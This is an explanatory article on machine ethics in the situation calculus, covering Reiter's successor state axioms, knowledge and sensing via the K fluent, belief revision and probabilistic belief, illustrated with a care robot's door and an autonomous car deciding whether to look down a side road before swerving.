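# Machine ethics in the situation calculus: ethical reasoning with incomplete knowledge

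## Machine ethics and the logic of action

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence and philosophy that studies how a machine could make decisions by ethical principles. In one approach, a designer uses formal logic to describe what each action does to the world and to state a principle for judging plans. A program then derives which plans are acceptable. Designers often describe the actions in the situation calculus, a logic that the computer scientist John McCarthy first sketched around 1960. When extended to represent knowledge, this logic can also describe a machine that has to choose while it is unsure of the facts, such as a robot that does not know whether anyone is still inside a burning building.

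The philosopher James Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, asked whether a machine can represent ethics explicitly and then act effectively on that knowledge. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) calls such a machine an explicit ethical agent and distinguishes it from three other kinds. An ethical impact agent only needs to have ethical effects, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built in checks on the customer's balance and a daily limit. An explicit ethical agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". It has general principles, applies them to many kinds of situation and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adults are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality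 and free will. Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research because trying to build one does not require first settling whether a machine can be conscious.

Moral philosophers disagree about which principles a machine should act on. Under consequentialism, whether an action is right depends solely on its consequences, so two plans that lead to the same outcome are morally equivalent, whatever the agent did on the way. Under deontology, an action's rightness depends on whether it accords with the agent's duties, so breaking a promise can be wrong even when it produces the best outcome available.

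Consequentialism has dominated machine ethics so far. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues attribute this to its being more intuitive and easier to compute. Their running example is a robot in an office building where a fire has just started on the top floor. The robot can put the fire out, help the employees leave, or raise the alarm and call the fire department. A consequentialist robot has to predict how each choice would affect the building and the people, while one with duties has to work out which choices would break a duty and under what conditions. Both calculations need a precise description of the robot's possible actions and their effects.

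### Actions, situations and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will achieve its goal. They defined a situation as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can describe such a state completely, so their program would hold only some facts about it. Ray Reiter later gave the situation calculus the form that most work on machine ethics uses, chiefly in the book *Knowledge in Action* (2001). In Reiter's version, a situation is a history, the sequence of actions performed so far. The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

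A care robot at the door to a resident's room might have five actions: knock, lock, unlock, open and close. The term do(open, do(unlock, S0)), read from the inside out, is the situation after the robot has unlocked the door and then opened it. As a plan, the same sequence is [unlock, open].

A fluent is a property whose truth can change from one situation to the next. The door needs two fluents, Locked(s) and Open(s), and the situation is always the last argument. Each formula names the situations it describes, so one formula can describe several, and none of them is marked as the current one, as Brachman and Levesque (2003) point out. This lets the program reason about events that will never happen. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a Mr Smith who has an offer of $250 for a car. The sale will not take place and most of its consequences are undetermined, but enough is determined for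 Smith to decide against it. Similarly, an agent that compares plans on ethical grounds has to judge the plans it rejects from a partial description of their consequences.

Because situations are histories, different situations can share the same state, a word Limarga and colleagues use for the set of fluents that are true in a situation. If the robot unlocks the door and locks it again, every fluent returns to its starting value, but do(lock, do(unlock, S0)) is a different situation from S0. The two situations are equivalent under a consequentialist principle, which compares states, but not under a duty never to touch the lock, which the robot has broken by unlocking and relocking the door.

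The predicate Poss(a, s) is true when the agent can perform action a in situation s. For each action, the designer writes one precondition axiom that states when the action is possible. In the formulas below, ≡ means "if and only if", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not" and → "implies".

- Poss(knock, s) ≡ true
- Poss(lock, s) ≡ ¬Locked(s) ∧ ¬Open(s)
- Poss(unlock, s) ≡ Locked(s)
- Poss(open, s) ≡ ¬Locked(s) ∧ ¬Open(s)
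- Poss(close, s) ≡ Open(s)

These axioms are already an idealisation, because they leave out other things that can prevent an action, such as a snapped key or a rusted hinge. McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a telephone call, which may fail because the page with the number is missing, the caller is blind, or the company printed the wrong entry, and the list can be extended indefinitely. The usual response, which *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) states openly, is to ignore the minor qualifications and assume that the listed preconditions are the only ones.

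### The frame problem and Reiter's answer to it

Next come the effects. Four short axioms cover everything the robot's actions do to the door:

- Locked(do(lock, s))
- ¬Locked(do(unlock, s))
- Open(do(open, s))
- ¬Open(do(close, s))

If the robot knocks on a locked door, we would expect the door to stay locked, but the four axioms do not imply this because they do not rule out that knocking releases the lock. McCarthy and Hayes found the same gap when they tried to prove that a person could look up a number and then make a call. The proof failed until they added a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Each non-effect needs its own frame axiom, and the designer would have to think of them all. Soutchanski puts the worst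 case at about 2 × A × F frame axioms for A actions and F fluents, since a fluent may stay true or stay false. The door example could need 20, and a robot with 100 actions and 50 fluents could need 10,000.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what the paper's subtitle calls a simple solution "(sometimes)". It starts by rewriting the effect axioms so that they range over all actions. "Locked is true after lock" becomes

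a = lock → Locked(do(a, s))

and the axiom for unlock becomes

a = unlock → ¬Locked(do(a, s)).

The second step is an assumption: the designer has listed every way in which the fluent can change. If the door goes from unlocked to locked, the action must have been lock. If it goes from locked to unlocked, the action must have been unlock:

¬Locked(s) ∧ Locked(do(a, s)) → a = lock

Locked(s) ∧ ¬Locked(do(a, s)) → a = unlock

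The last formula is equivalent to Locked(s) ∧ a ≠ unlock → Locked(do(a, s)), which is a frame axiom for every action at once, including any that the designer adds later. Putting the four formulas together gives a single biconditional, the successor state axiom for Locked:

Locked(do(a, s)) ≡ a = lock ∨ (Locked(s) ∧ a ≠ unlock)

In words, the door is locked after an action exactly when the action was locking it, or it was locked before and the action was not unlocking it. The axiom for Open has the same shape:

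Open(do(a, s)) ≡ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

For any fluent F the general form is

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)),

where x stands for the objects involved, γ⁺ collects all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ collects those under which a makes F false. The designer must also make sure that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are never true together, and must add unique names axioms, which state that lock, unlock and the rest are different actions. Without them nothing would rule out that knock and unlock are two names for one act. Leaving the unique names axioms aside, a domain now needs F + A axioms, one for each fluent and one precondition for each action. That makes 7 for the door and 150 for the larger robot.

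The word "sometimes" in Reiter's subtitle covers several restrictions that Soutchanski lists: actions happen one at a time, have definite effects and take no time, and the designer has already worked any indirect effects into the axioms. Reiter's solution is generally good enough for logic-based AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The same entry treats as open the wider question that philosophers took from it, which is how a reasoner could tell which of its beliefs an action bears on. Reiter's method leaves that question to the designer, which is a problem in ethics because the designer may overlook a harm. Suppose that opening the door also sets off an alarm that terrifies the resident, and that the designer forgot to mention it. If the theory has a fluent for the resident's distress but the fluent's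 axiom omits the alarm, the theory proves that opening the door causes no distress.

### Three actions, one fluent

Suppose the door starts locked and shut, so Locked(S0) and ¬Open(S0) hold, and the plan is [knock, unlock, open]. The successor state axiom for the fluent Locked has two parts on its right-hand side, and Locked is true after an action if either part is true.

| Action a | Is a = lock? | Locked before, and a ≠ unlock? | Locked afterwards |
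|---|---|---|---|
| knock | no | yes | true |
| unlock | no | no, because a is unlock | false |
| open | no | no, because Locked was already false | false |

The first row is the inference that does not follow from the effect axioms alone. The third row is the same kind of inference for a false fluent: opening the door does not lock it again.

A plan is executable if each action is possible in the situation where it is performed. In Reiter's definition, as Limarga and colleagues give it, a situation s is executable when Poss(a, s′) holds for every do(a, s′) on the way to s, including s itself. The robot's plan to knock, unlock the door and then open it is executable. The robot can always knock, it can unlock the door because the door is still locked, and it can then open the door because it is unlocked and still shut. If the last two actions were swapped, the plan would not be executable,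 since the robot would be trying to open a locked door.

Executability has to be checked separately because the successor state axioms apply to impossible actions too. For example, they make Open true after an attempt to open a locked door. An older form of the axiom, which Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter use in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, avoids this by applying only when Poss(a, s) holds. With the newer form, a plan that no robot can carry out could satisfy an ethical principle that favours open doors. Limarga and colleagues therefore apply their principles only to executable plans.

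The door domain now has nearly everything in a basic action theory, the full set of axioms describing a domain. It has precondition axioms, successor state axioms, unique names axioms for actions and a description of the initial situation. It still needs a small set of foundational axioms, the same for every domain, which fix the structure of situations. Nothing comes before S0. Every situation is reachable from S0 by repeated use of do, and two situations are identical only if the same actions in the same order produced them. Situations therefore form a tree that branches with each choice of action, and the branches never rejoin. Soutchanski cites a theorem by Pirri and Reiter that such a theory is consistent exactly when its initial description and unique names axioms are consistent with each other. A designer who keeps to the format can keep adding actions without introducing a contradiction,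 though the axioms may still be wrong about the world.

### Why the logic appeals to machine ethics

Suppose there is a fire in the corridor, the resident cannot get out through a locked door, and the designer adds one ethical rule, that a plan is impermissible if it ends with the door locked. The plan [knock] breaks the rule and [knock, unlock, open] does not. Each verdict is a theorem, proved from a few lines that anyone can read, so someone who disagrees has to say which line is wrong. Perhaps the rule is too crude, since a shut door also keeps smoke out, or perhaps the door was never locked. The designer can correct either the ethical rule or the factual error without changing the inference procedure.

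Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, count both points among the main arguments for building systems on explicit knowledge. Such a system can in principle justify a decision from its stored facts and the steps it took. For example, it could report that it rejected an effective drug because the patient is allergic to that class of drugs. They also acknowledge that the reasoning is often computationally hard. Moor would also use justification to test a robot's ethical competence. He argues that people disagree too much about right and wrong for a comparison with human choices to settle the matter, so asking the robot for its reasons is a more credible test. McCarthy and Hayes proposed something similar in 1969 with their "Missouri program", whose motto was "Show me". An experimenter would present the program with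 a proof that it ought to do something, and it would check the steps and act if they held, without searching for strategies itself.

Many formal languages allow proofs, and van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, had already combined logics of duty, knowledge and action to model moral argument about information technology. The situation calculus adds plans as objects in the language. A contributor to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) called this essential, because one can then use other formulas to inspect plans and reason about them. Limarga and colleagues chose the calculus because it is among the most established frameworks for reasoning about action and is easy to translate into others. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation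 Calculus*, use it to rank whole histories by how well they comply with a set of norms, which would be awkward in a language that only described states.

### What the robot does not know

So far the robot has had every fact it needed, but if we remove Locked(S0), the axioms no longer settle whether the door is locked. The logic allows such gaps, and Soutchanski's own example leaves open which block is on top of another. But the robot can no longer prove that [open] is executable, because the door may be locked, or that [unlock, open] is, because the door may already be unlocked. It would be sensible to try the handle first, but doing so changes neither Locked nor Open, so in this theory it would accomplish nothing. Nor can any formula state that the robot does not know whether the door is locked, because the axioms describe only how things are, not the agent's view of them.

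*A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013) treats situations as histories, so an agent that knows what it has done knows which situation it is in, but not necessarily what is true there. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated this problem with a combination safe. Under their axiom, if a person at the safe dials its combination, the safe opens. This holds even for people who don't know the combination. To fix the example, they added a function for a person's idea of the combination, which they admitted was ad hoc.

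This difference matters for ethics. If a child is locked inside the safe, it follows from the axioms that a bystander has a plan that would free the child. Under a principle that it is wrong to leave a removable harm in place, the bystander would then be wrong not to dial a number that nobody had told them. To avoid this verdict, the theory must represent the bystander's ignorance, usually with an additional fluent, K, which relates each situation to the situations the agent considers possible.

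## How a machine's knowledge and sensing are represented

If the care robot does not know whether the door is locked, the world could be either of two ways as far as it can tell. In modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, these are called possible worlds, and a statement is necessary if it is true in all of them. The computer scientist Robert Moore brought this idea into the situation calculus in 1980. As Hofmann explains in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2023), Moore treated situations as the possible worlds and related them with the fluent K. K(s′, s) is true when an agent in situation s might, for all it knows, be in situation s′. Each such s′ is called a K-alternative to s.

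Knowledge is then truth in every K-alternative. With ∀ for "for all", and φ[s′] for the statement φ evaluated in s′, the definition is:

Knows(φ, s) means ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ[s′])

Suppose the door is locked in the initial situation S0, and S1 is another initial situation that differs only in that the door is unlocked. If these two situations are the K-alternatives to S0, the robot knows that the door is shut, because it is shut in both. It does not know whether the door is locked, because the door is locked in S0 and unlocked in S1. We can write this ignorance as ¬Knows(Locked, S0) ∧ ¬Knows(¬Locked, S0).

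No action leads from S0 to S1, so the theory now has several initial situations, each the root of its own tree. The same precondition and successor state axioms apply in every tree, so the robot always knows how its actions work, even though it is unsure of the facts. To model a robot that does not know that opening the door sets off an alarm, a designer has to make the effect depend on a fluent that differs between K-alternatives, such as whether the alarm is armed.

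### What the agent knows about its own knowledge

The designer chooses the agent's initial K-alternatives, but K has to meet some conditions if it is to represent knowledge. Scherl, in *A situation-calculus model of knowledge and belief based on thinking about justifications*, always requires K to be reflexive and lists other conditions that a designer can add, among them the Euclidean one:

- Reflexive: K(s, s)
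- Euclidean: K(s′, s) ∧ K(s″, s) → K(s″, s′)

Reflexivity means that every situation is a K-alternative to itself. If the agent knows φ, then φ is true in all the K-alternatives, including the actual situation.

The Euclidean condition makes any two K-alternatives to the same situation K-alternatives to each other. Together with reflexivity, this means that S0 and S1 have exactly the same K-alternatives, so the robot would know the same things in S1 as in S0, including that the door is shut. "The robot knows that the door is shut" is therefore true in every K-alternative, which means that the robot knows that it knows this. By the same reasoning, it knows that it does not know whether the door is locked. Unlike people, who often fail to notice what they do not know, the robot can always tell, so it can follow a rule such as "check first if you do not know". The definition also idealises the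 agent by making it know everything that follows logically from what it knows.

McCarthy and Hayes's safe example also requires distinguishing between knowing that the safe has a combination and knowing what it is. A bystander who doesn't know the combination has a K-alternative for each one that the safe might have. The safe has some combination in all of them, so the bystander knows that there is one. This is written Knows(∃z combination = z, s), where ∃ means "there is". Knowing what the combination is requires the same number to be correct in every K-alternative, which is written ∃z Knows(combination = z, s). Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, add an action of reading the number from a piece of paper and show that the agent knows the combination afterwards. A designer can therefore write the theory so that a bystander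 is to blame for leaving the safe shut only if the bystander knew the combination.

### How actions change what the agent knows

Since K is a fluent, it needs a successor state axiom. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, found one by extending Reiter's solution to the frame problem. Scherl's later paper writes it as follows:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ (s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ SR(a, s) = SR(a, s′))

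SR(a, s) is the sensing result, the reading the agent gets from doing action a in situation s. If the action is trying the door handle, the reading is "yes" when the door is locked and "no" otherwise. An action that senses nothing always gives the same reading, such as "OK".

According to the axiom, s″ is a K-alternative after the agent has done a in s exactly when there is an s′ that meets four conditions:

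- s″ = do(a, s′): s″ is the result of doing the same action in s′. The agent therefore knows which action it has just done.
- K(s′, s): s′ was a K-alternative before the action. The agent never has to reconsider a possibility that it had ruled out.
- Poss(a, s′): the action was possible in s′. A robot that has just opened a door can rule out every situation in which the door was locked.
- SR(a, s) = SR(a, s′): the agent would have got the same reading in s′ as it actually got.

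With an ordinary action the readings always match, so the new K-alternatives are the situations that result from doing the action in each old K-alternative where it is possible. The axioms for the other fluents determine the action's effects in each one. If an agent drops a vase that it knows to be fragile, the vase breaks in every K-alternative, so the agent knows without looking that the vase is broken. If the care robot knocks on the door, it still does not know whether the door is locked.

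Sensing removes K-alternatives. When the robot tries the handle in S0, the reading is "yes". In S1 it would have been "no", so do(try, S1) is not a K-alternative to do(try, S0). The robot now knows that the door is locked, although nothing about the door has changed. Scherl and Levesque also found that their axiom gives an agent memory as a side effect, so the agent continues to know something until a relevant fact changes. The designer has to impose reflexivity and the Euclidean condition only on the initial situations, because both persist as long as the agent does only what is possible.

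Sensing can return more detailed readings than "yes" or "no". *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) gives a driverless-car example in which one sensing action returns the percentage of damage to the car. The designer can also restrict when a reading is informative. In this example, the car has to be at the garage.

### The car and the side road

In *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues use this theory of knowledge to guide ethical choices. In their driving scenario, an autonomous car cannot stop in time to avoid a pedestrian ahead. It can go straight on, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car has not sensed that road. It can perform a sense-left action before it chooses.

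The smallest model of the car's uncertainty has two initial situations:

| | S0 (actual) | S1 |
|---|---|---|
| People ahead | one | one |
| People on the side road | two | none |
| K-alternative before sensing? | yes | yes |
| Reading from sense-left | occupied | clear |
| Still a K-alternative, one step on, after sensing? | yes | no |

Let Clear(s) be true when the side road is empty in situation s. The car knows that the side road is clear if Knows(Clear, s) holds. It knows whether the side road is clear if it knows either Clear or ¬Clear. Before sensing, it knows neither. After sensing, it knows that there are people on the side road, so it knows whether the road is clear.

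Before it looks, the car knows that looking would tell it whether the road is occupied, because in its two K-alternatives, S0 and S1, it would learn that the road is occupied and clear, respectively. A program can therefore determine that sensing is useful before the sensor reading is available. Actions take no time in the model, so looking causes no delay, but a real car that is too close to stop might not have time to look.

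Designers must be careful where they put the negation. Before sensing, ¬Knows(Clear, S0) is true but Knows(¬Clear, S0) is false. The rule "do not swerve when you know that the side road is occupied" therefore permits the car to swerve without looking, while the rule "swerve only when you know that the side road is clear" forbids it.

If the car swerves without looking, its K-alternatives are do(swerve, S0), where it has hit two people, and do(swerve, S1), where it has hit nobody. It does not know whether it has killed anyone, whereas if it had gone straight it would know that it had killed one person. An ethical principle that ranks options by what the car knows has to compare sets of outcomes like these.

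The result also depends on which possibilities the designer includes. If we add a third initial situation with one person on the side road, the reading "occupied" leaves two K-alternatives, and the car would need a sensor that counts people to know whether swerving would kill one person or two.

### Mistaken beliefs

Because knowledge is always true in this theory, it cannot describe a car that is wrongly certain the side road is clear. Giving up reflexivity and making S1 the only K-alternative to S0 would allow this mistake, but would leave the car with no K-alternatives once it looked left and got the reading "occupied". The axiom would remove S1 because the reading there would have been "clear". Every statement is true in all members of an empty set, so by the definition the car would then "know" every statement, including both that the road is clear and that it is occupied. Any duty that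 begins "if the agent knows that" would apply.

Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, solve this by ranking the K-alternatives. A function pl gives each initial situation a natural number, with lower numbers for more plausible situations, and actions leave the number unchanged. The agent believes whatever is true in all of its most plausible K-alternatives:

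Believes(φ, s) means ∀s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ ∀s″ (K(s″, s) → pl(s′) ≤ pl(s″)) → φ[s′])

Suppose that the side road is usually empty, so the designer sets pl(S1) = 0 and pl(S0) = 1. Both are K-alternatives, but S1 is more plausible, so the car mistakenly believes that the road is clear. When it looks, the axiom for K removes the successor of S1. The successor of S0 is now the most plausible situation left, so the car believes that the road is occupied. This is belief revision, in which an agent gives up an old belief because new information contradicts it. In Shapiro and colleagues' example, an agent believes that the light in the next room is off, then walks in and senses that it is on.

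Their agent can also tell why its belief changed. After finding the light on, it believes that it was wrong before. If it had switched the light on itself, it would believe that it had been right before and that the world had since changed. An agent that has to account for its decisions needs to be able to say whether it was mistaken or the world changed.

Revision works only if the designer has included a K-alternative that fits the readings. If no initial situation has people on the side road, the set is empty again after the car looks. The readings must also be correct, because one false reading permanently removes the actual situation. Ma (2011), in *Belief Change with Noisy Sensing in the Situation Calculus*, extends the framework to sensors that sometimes err and shows that the agent can still identify the actual situation if the ratio of noisy to accurate sensing actions is limited.

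A belief can also be true by luck. Scherl discusses an example from philosophy in which Henry drives through an area with fake barns, sees a real one and concludes that it is a barn. Most people would hesitate to call this knowledge, because Henry would have thought the same of a fake. But if none of the fakes are red and Henry sees a red barn, his conclusion is well founded. K does not distinguish the two cases. Scherl adds another fluent that records the evidence for each thing the agent knows, so the theory can represent both routes to the conclusion. Someone outside the theory still has to decide which evidence is good, since Henry does not know about the fakes.

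### Unreliable sensors and degrees of belief

Real sensors make errors, and a theory with only K makes poor use of their readings. Bacchus and colleagues consider a sensor that can be wrong by up to 2 units. If it gives many readings ranging from 2.8 to 3.1, the agent knows only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings of 3 do not narrow this range, though we would expect them to make the agent more confident that the value is close to 3.

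Bacchus and colleagues therefore give each K-alternative a weight, p(s′, s), which is never negative. The agent's degree of belief in φ is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where φ is true:

Bel(φ, s) = Σ{s′ : φ[s′]} p(s′, s) / Σs′ p(s′, s)

The numerator sums the weights of the situations where φ is true, and the denominator sums the weights of all the situations. After a reading, the agent multiplies the weight of each K-alternative by the likelihood of getting that reading in that situation. If sensing does not change the world and the reading depends only on the true value of what the agent is sensing, the result is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

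Suppose the car's sense-left action gives the correct reading 90% of the time, and the car starts with a 50% probability that the side road is occupied. The reading is "occupied".

| | Occupied (S0) | Clear (S1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before sensing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the reading "occupied" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New weight | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Degree of belief | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 |

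If the car looks again and gets the same reading, its degree of belief that the road is occupied rises to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. This assumes the errors are independent. If mud on the lens causes one error, it will probably cause another. Because a situation is a history, the designer can allow for this by making the likelihood of a reading depend on earlier ones.

The starting weights matter as much as the sensor. If the car begins with a degree of belief of only 0.1 that the side road is occupied, the same reading raises it to 0.5. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot has a degree of belief of 1/2 that it is at position 10 and 1/8 for each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor gives the correct position half the time and is otherwise off by one. After a reading of 11, the robot still considers 10 most likely, with a degree of belief of 4/7 compared with 2/7 for 11.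 A second reading of 11 makes the two equally likely.

What an agent should conclude from a reading also depends on how the reading came about. Bacchus and colleagues describe a sensor that can detect a book in a room only if the light is on. The agent initially considers all four combinations of book and light equally likely. If it detects the book, it should be certain that the light is on, whereas updating only on the fact that there is a book would leave the probability of the light being on at 1/2. How the sensor works also matters when it detects nothing. Suppose a car's camera gives the same blank reading for an empty road as for a dark one, and the four combinations of people and light are again equally likely. A blank reading rules out only people on a lit road. People are on the road in one of the three remaining cases, so the degree of belief that people are there should fall only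 from 1/2 to 1/3.

The 90% sensor can give the car a high degree of belief that the side road is clear, but however many readings the car takes, it will never know this, because either reading is possible in either situation and so neither removes a K-alternative. A rule that lets the car swerve only when it knows the side road is clear will therefore never let it swerve. The designer could instead require a degree of belief of at least, say, 0.99. But choosing that number means deciding how much risk to impose on the people who might be there, which is an ethical decision that the logic does not settle.

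Actions can be unreliable too. The axiom for K assumes that the agent knows exactly which action it has done, but a robot that tries to move 3 metres may move 3.2 or 2.8 without being able to tell. Bacchus and colleagues treat these as different actions that the agent cannot distinguish. After the agent does one of them, the K-alternatives include the results of all the others that were possible. Each move therefore makes the robot less certain of its position, until it senses again. They treat dropping a fragile object in the same way, as two actions that the agent cannot tell apart, one that breaks the object, with a likelihood of 0.8, and one that does not.

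### Several agents

To describe more than one agent, the designer adds an agent argument to both K and Knows. Khan and Soutchanski write K(agt, s′, s) to mean that in situation s, the agent agt thinks it could be in s′. In their axiom for K, every agent learns that an action has happened, but only the agent that does the sensing learns the reading.

Suppose a remote operator is supervising the car and also does not know whether the side road is clear. After the car senses left, its only K-alternative is the actual situation, but the operator still has two, do(sense-left, S0) and do(sense-left, S1). In the first, the car knows that the road is occupied, and in the second it knows that the road is clear. The operator therefore knows that the car knows whether the road is clear, but does not know whether it is. If the operator then orders the car to swerve without asking for the reading, the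 theory can represent that the operator did not know whether the road was clear and knew that they could have found out from the car.

This assumes that every agent notices every action, which Khan and Soutchanski adopt partly to avoid belief revision. But an operator may miss an action or mistake it for another. Fang and Liu (2013), in *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, rank both actions and situations by plausibility. When an action happens, each agent updates its ranking of situations, giving priority to its ranking of the actions, so two agents can end up with different beliefs about what happened.

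## Choosing plans by their known consequences

A car that can represent what it does not know still needs a principle for choosing between swerving and going straight. In *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*, Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues (2020) encoded a consequentialist and a deontological approach, applied both to examples from driving and social robotics, and found that they led to different choices. A year later, Pagnucco and colleagues added a representation of the agent's knowledge, and again applied their work to driving and social robots. Their agent judges a plan by the consequences it knows of or expects, which may differ from the actual ones.

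In the method of Pagnucco and colleagues, a designer specifies what the agent initially knows, the precondition and successor state axioms, a goal, and a goodness function, which gives each outcome an ethical value. They propose two ways to choose plans using this specification, and add a treatment of duty that works with either.

### Judging a plan by its outcome

The first proposal considers only the final outcome. A plan is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

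- It reaches the goal.
- It is executable.
- Its outcome is morally no less desirable than the outcomes of the alternatives.

The first two are conditions that any planner would impose, and ethics enters with the third. But an agent with incomplete knowledge can have a plan that will work without knowing that it will. If the care robot's door happens to be unlocked, the plan [open] will succeed, but a robot that does not know this would be relying on luck. For the robot to know in an initial situation s that a plan π will achieve a goal G, the plan has to succeed in every K-alternative:

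∀s′ (K(s′, s) → executable(do(π, s′)) ∧ G(do(π, s′)))

Belle (2023), in *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias*, defines fairness for an automated loan agent in terms of what the agent knows. A fair agent must know that its plan will end in a loan for the applicant, and must never learn the applicant's protected attributes, such as gender, along the way.

The wording of the third condition matters when a designer cannot rank all outcomes on one scale. If the goodness function returns numbers, "no less desirable" means the same as "at least as desirable". But a designer may be unwilling to say whether a resident's broken wrist is worse than a night without heating for the whole floor. Neither outcome is then less desirable than the other, so the condition allows both plans, whereas "at least as desirable" would rule out both.

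### Judging the whole sequence of actions

The second proposal considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal, because sequences contain information that final outcomes lack. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a trolley of linen. It can go straight to the ward, or it can first leave the trolley in front of a fire exit while it does another errand. Both plans end with the linen delivered and the exit clear, so a goodness function that depends only on the final state gives them the same value. Only a principle that also covers the intermediate situations can count the danger of the blocked exit against the second plan.

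The designer then has to decide how to score a sequence, and the obvious methods have side effects. One method is to add up the goodness of every situation along the way. Suppose someone is already injured and each situation with an injured person counts as −1. A robot that helps at once scores −1, for the initial situation. A robot that first looks for the best way to help scores −2, although looking makes nothing worse.

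Another method is to score a sequence by its worst situation. This removes the penalty for looking, but a robot that injures someone and then treats the injury gets the same score as one that injures someone and leaves. The first proposal distinguishes these plans because they end differently, so scoring sequences can lose distinctions as well as add them.

A designer can also keep the first proposal and make the final state carry a record of what happened. For the linen robot, this takes one more fluent:

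HasBlocked(do(a, s)) ≡ a = block ∨ HasBlocked(s)

Once the robot has blocked the exit, HasBlocked stays true even after the robot moves the trolley, so the goodness function can penalise the plan for it. But the designer has to predict which passing events will matter and add a fluent for each. The technique is also relevant to duties because, according to Belle, Pagnucco and colleagues formalise both consequentialist and deontological principles in terms of "desirable" states. If a duty concerns what the agent did, such as keeping a promise, a fluent has to record whether the agent did it.

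The problem does not arise in the car scenario because death is permanent, so anyone the car kills on the way is still dead in the final state.

### Why the car should look first

In the driving scenario from Pagnucco and colleagues, suppose the car's goal is to get past the junction, which it can do by either road, and the goodness of an outcome is minus the number of people the car kills. One person is on the road ahead, and the car does not know whether the side road is occupied (S0, the actual situation) or empty (S1).

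| Plan | Goodness in S0 (two people on the side road) | Goodness in S1 (side road empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve | −2 | 0 |
| Look left, then go straight | −1 | −1 |
| Look left, then swerve | −2 | 0 |
| Look left, then swerve if the road is clear and go straight if not | −1 | 0 |

Someone who could see both roads would judge going straight better than swerving. The car cannot conclude this before it looks, because swerving is better in S1, which it cannot yet rule out. If it had no way to look, it would need a further rule for weighing the two K-alternatives.

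Because the car can check the side road first, it does not need such a rule. The plan in the last row is at least as good as every other plan in both columns, and better than each of them in one. It is therefore the best choice whatever probability the car assigns to the side road being occupied, as long as neither possibility can be ruled out. Pagnucco and colleagues similarly note that going straight always kills someone, but a car that senses left first can make a more informed decision.

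When the car carries out this plan, it gets the reading "occupied" and goes straight. The pedestrian ahead dies, just as if the car had never looked. But looking would have saved a life in S1, and the car could not rule out S1 beforehand. Looking is therefore better than going straight blindly if we judge plans by what the car knows, even though both plans have the same outcome in the actual situation.

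For a car that counts only deaths, looking at the side road has ethical value only if some possible reading would change what the car does. If there could be at most one person on the side road, swerving would never kill more people than going straight, so the car could swerve without looking. The same is true if there are three people ahead and at most two on the side road.

The car does not always need complete information. Suppose "occupied" could mean one person or two. After that reading, the car knows that swerving would kill at least one person. Going straight kills exactly one, so it is at least as good as swerving in every remaining K-alternative. A sensor that counted people would therefore not change the choice.

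### Plans that branch

In the best plan in the table, the car's second action depends on what it sees, so the plan is not a fixed sequence of actions. A program that compares only fixed sequences would miss it. The program would also give the car no reason to look, since each sequence that begins with looking has the same values as the same sequence without looking. If the car did look, the program could compare the plans again and make a good choice, but something else would have to make the car look.

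Belle recommends treating an agent's conduct as a program whose steps depend on observations and may include loops, in contrast to the single decisions common in machine learning. The car's program would be:

sense-left; if Knows(Clear) then swerve, else go straight

The condition has to be about what the car knows. Without looking, the car cannot follow the program "if Clear then swerve, else go straight", because it does not know which instruction applies. Yet evaluating this program separately in each K-alternative gives −1 in S0 and 0 in S1, which is as good as the best plan in the table. If the condition is Knows(Clear) and the car still does not look, it goes straight in both K-alternatives, because it knows in neither that the road is clear. The value is then −1 in both. Adding the action sense-left raises the value in S1 to 0 and changes nothing else, so this increase is what looking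 contributes.

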